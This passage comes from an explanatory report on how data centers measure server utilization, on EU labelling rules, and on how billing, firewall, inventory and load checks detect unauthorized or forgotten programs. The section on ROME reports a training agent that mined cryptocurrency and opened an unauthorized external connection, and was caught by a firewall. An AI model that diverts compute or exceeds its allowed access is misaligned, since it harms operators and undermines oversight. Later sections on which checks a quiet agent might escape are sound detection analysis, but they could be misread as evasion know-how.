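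Server capacity is the closest measure to utilization. Operators calculate it by adding up their servers' scores on the Server Efficiency Rating Tool, so the total is the same whether the servers work all year or sit idle.

Nobody could reliably work out utilization from the energy figures either. Suppose a data center has 1,000 kilowatts of installed IT equipment, all of it servers, and they use 4.8 gigawatt-hours in a year, an average draw of about 55 percent of the maximum. Under the linear power model, their utilization would be 10 percent if they idle at half of peak power, but 36 percent if they idle at 30 percent of peak.

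The Commission also keeps each data center's figures confidential and publishes only national and EU-wide results. Even if it added utilization to the list, an annual average for a whole building could not reveal one extra program. The requirement would help indirectly, because operators would have to install software that collects readings from their servers and could then use those readings for other purposes. Requirements seem to change what operators collect. The share of operators that track water use rose from 47 percent in 2025 to more than half in 2026, and Donnellan and colleagues attribute the rise to public pressure and new laws.

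Colocation would remain a problem. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data center operators' association, points out that colocation providers neither own their clients' IT equipment nor have access to it. If a customer does not watch its own servers, the provider can usually see only their power use and network traffic.

#### A label that can penalize switching servers off

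The EU is also introducing an energy label for data centers, with classes from A to G. The European Commission's March draft, *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), added no utilization indicator and would have dropped the data traffic figures. The law firm Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) describes a revised July draft that still graded only water use and power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is a data center's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses, so a lower number is better.

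An operator can make its PUE worse by switching off idle servers. Take a data center whose IT equipment draws 1,000 kilowatts and whose cooling and other systems draw 500. Its PUE is 1.5, which is class D. The operator finds idle servers that draw 200 kilowatts and turns them off, and the other systems then need 50 kilowatts less. The new PUE is

(800 + 450) ÷ 800 = 1.56.

The data center now uses 17 percent less power, but it has dropped to class E. An operator who cares mainly about the label therefore has little reason to look for idle servers or to ask what the nearly idle ones are running.

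The Commission published the regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on September 21. The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to comment, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. According to Linklaters, a review due by the end of 2028 may consider indicators of IT equipment performance. The Commission is separately preparing minimum performance standards for data centers. The consultation ends on December 14 and the proposal is expected in the second quarter of 2027, according to *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) from ManagEnergy, an EU energy program.

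### Live alarms without long-term averages

An operator that doesn't record average utilization may still have alarms. Donnellan and Dietrich report that systems teams use utilization and power readings in real time, for instance to keep circuits from overloading at busy times, but fewer than a third of their respondents combined these readings into reports. The 2026 survey also found that IT teams monitor and manage server utilization, though few organizations treat it as an important sustainability metric.

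Administrators who monitor servers live usually look for ones that are too busy. The Uptime Institute gives the example of an administrator who sees a server regularly approach 80 percent utilization, or spike to 100, and concludes that the application needs more hardware. This administrator would notice a program that took every idle core, but might miss one that raised a server's utilization from 10 to 60 percent.

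To notice the smaller change, the operator needs old readings to compare with the new ones. These take up little storage space. One reading a minute from each of 1,000 servers comes to about 526 million readings a year, or 8.4 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Yet according to the Uptime Institute, most data centers in 2023 had no software to collect and combine average utilization and power readings.

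Someone also has to look at the results, and more than half of the respondents in the 2026 survey had difficulty finding qualified candidates for open jobs. Software could take over some of this work, and 71 percent said they would trust a properly trained AI system to analyze sensor data or prioritize alarms. That figure doesn't show how many already use such a system, and the question was about running a data center in general rather than finding unauthorized programs.

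### Security, billing and inventory

Other kinds of monitoring look for different signs, and an agent that barely affects CPU utilization may be much more visible to them.

Security monitoring looks for activity that breaks a rule or resembles an attack. A firewall, for example, checks network traffic against a list of what the organization allows. The traffic's destination usually matters most, because the amount can be tiny. The customer service agents in Sreenivasa's tests sent about 6,900 tokens every 2.7 seconds. At four bytes per token, that is about 80 kilobits per second, or less than a thousandth of one percent of a 10-gigabit connection. Nobody would spot that on a chart of total traffic, but if the server normally connects only to a payroll database, a connection to an AI company is easy to see in a list of destinations.

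Billing can be even more sensitive. An agent that kept up the same pace all day would make 32,000 calls and send about 220 million tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, a program that uses only about 1 percent of one core would add about $220 a day to the company's bill, before any discount for repeated text. But if the company spends $50,000 a day on AI models, $220 is 0.4 percent of the total and can go unnoticed, just as one server's load can in a fleet average. An accountant would notice it much more easily if each project had its own account and this project was supposed to have ended.

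Bills are less useful for finding programs that use only the company's own hardware, because the company gets no invoice for each program. In a rented cloud, a new virtual machine normally appears on the bill, but an extra program on a machine the company already rents at a fixed hourly price does not.

Inventory monitoring compares what is running with a list of what should be running. It can work at any load, so it is suited to finding an agent that mostly waits. However, it depends entirely on the list being accurate. If someone approved an agent for a three-month project and nobody removed the entry afterward, the agent still appears authorized. The list needs an owner and an end date for each program, and someone has to check that the owner still works there and still wants the results.

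Records of individual jobs can also help. The Uptime Institute recommends tracking scheduled jobs that stop before they finish and investigating the cause, because these jobs waste processor time. Such a record would show an abandoned program that fails and restarts every night, even if it ran for only a few minutes.

### The ROME agent and the firewall

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a research team linked to Alibaba, describes in detail how one case of unauthorized computing was discovered. The team was training ROME, a language model meant to work as an agent. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens whatever behavior succeeds. During these attempts, the agent could use tools and run code inside a restricted environment.

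Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, and the team met urgently. Some alerts were for attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and others were for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The researchers first took this for an ordinary security incident, such as an outside attacker or a badly configured network rule. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In the model's logs, they could see the agent starting the actions that had produced the traffic.

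The matching times alone might not have settled the question, because alerts could coincide with the agents' activity by chance if agents were running code most of the time. Suppose the firewall raised ten unrelated alerts. If agents were running code 30 percent of the time, the chance that all ten would fall within those periods is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. At 95 percent, the chance would be about 60 percent, and the match would be very weak evidence. The logs were stronger evidence because they recorded what the agent did.

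*Let It Flow* reports that the agent used some of the servers' graphics processors for cryptocurrency mining and opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. None of its tasks had asked for either. The researchers describe the behavior as a side effect of training an agent to use tools. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) refers to attempted mining, while the paper reports that the agent diverted computing capacity from training and raised costs. The researchers do not say how much capacity it used or how much money was involved.

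They also give no utilization figures for the incident. Companies try to keep training servers busy, so these probably had much less idle capacity than a typical enterprise server. Mining would raise the utilization reading on a graphics processor that was waiting for its next task, but if the processor was already fully busy, mining would slow the training without raising the reading.

The researchers say their "first signal came not from training curves", but training curves show how well a model is learning, not how busy the hardware is. The case therefore doesn't prove that load monitoring failed. The researchers may have had no alarm for unusual load, or the firewall may have been faster.

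### Would the same alarm find a forgotten agent?

The firewall caught ROME because the agent broke network rules, but an unattended agent might not break any. Suppose a company sets up an agent to sort customer emails, then moves that work elsewhere and forgets to stop the agent. The agent keeps reading the same mailbox and calling the same approved AI provider, so its traffic looks the same to the firewall as it did when someone wanted the results.

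The table compares how people could discover the two workloads. The forgotten-agent column is inferred from the measurements and calculations above, since nobody has published a comparable account of how such an agent was discovered.

| Route | ROME's mining | A forgotten agent that calls an approved remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Processor load | Used graphics processors; not the first sign | Usually less than half a point on a 64-core server |
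| Network traffic | Firewall alerts gave the first sign | Small, steady and permitted |
| Bills | Raised costs by an unstated amount | Daily charges from the provider while it works |
| Complaints | None reported | Very unlikely |
| Chance | Not involved | Possible when someone repairs, audits or replaces the server |

A bill or an inventory check looks like the most promising way to find the forgotten agent. If the agent has no new emails to sort, it makes few calls, and even the bill becomes a weak signal. An agent whose model runs on the company's own server sends nothing to a provider and produces no bill, but its processor load is much easier to notice.

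If a cryptocurrency mining program on an ordinary company server used all the available processor time, it would be easier to find by load than either agent. A server that normally runs at 10 percent would jump to nearly 100 percent, which would trigger even an alarm set at 80 percent.

Chance discoveries depend on someone having another reason to look. Mozilla, for example, checked its servers in 2012 after an inquiry from Wired. Replacing a server also gives someone a reason to look, because they have to decide what to move to the new machine. Operators in the 2026 survey replaced their servers after about 41 months on average. But a company that uses virtual machines can often move them to a new host without looking inside, and any forgotten program would move with them.

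### The cases nobody found

Known cases are a biased sample, because workloads that nobody discovers leave no public record. Suppose companies have 100 unauthorized or forgotten programs on their servers, of which 20 are miners that use a lot of processor time and 80 are agents that use little. If companies find 90 percent of the miners and 5 percent of the agents, the known cases will be 18 miners and 4 agents. Miners would then make up 82 percent of the known cases but only 20 percent of all cases. Someone who studied only the known cases would wrongly conclude that most such programs are conspicuous.

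Publication adds to the bias, so public accounts probably overstate the role of security alerts and understate the role of routine cleanup. A security team may write a report after a firewall alert, but an administrator who finds and deletes an old job has little reason to tell anyone outside the company. Companies may also prefer to keep embarrassing cases private. ROME's developers had an unusual reason to publish, since they were describing how they trained their model and later created safety training data in response to the incident.

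How easily unauthorized work is found also depends on the kind of machine it runs on. An AI training project records what its agents do, and the ROME researchers used those records to trace the traffic to its source. On a shared research cluster, users submit jobs under their own names and often wait for a free machine, so they have a reason to ask who is using the others. On a typical enterprise server, nobody is waiting for the idle cores. If an agent there keeps no log of its actions, a firewall alert could identify the machine, but the administrator would still have to work out which program sent the traffic and who started it.
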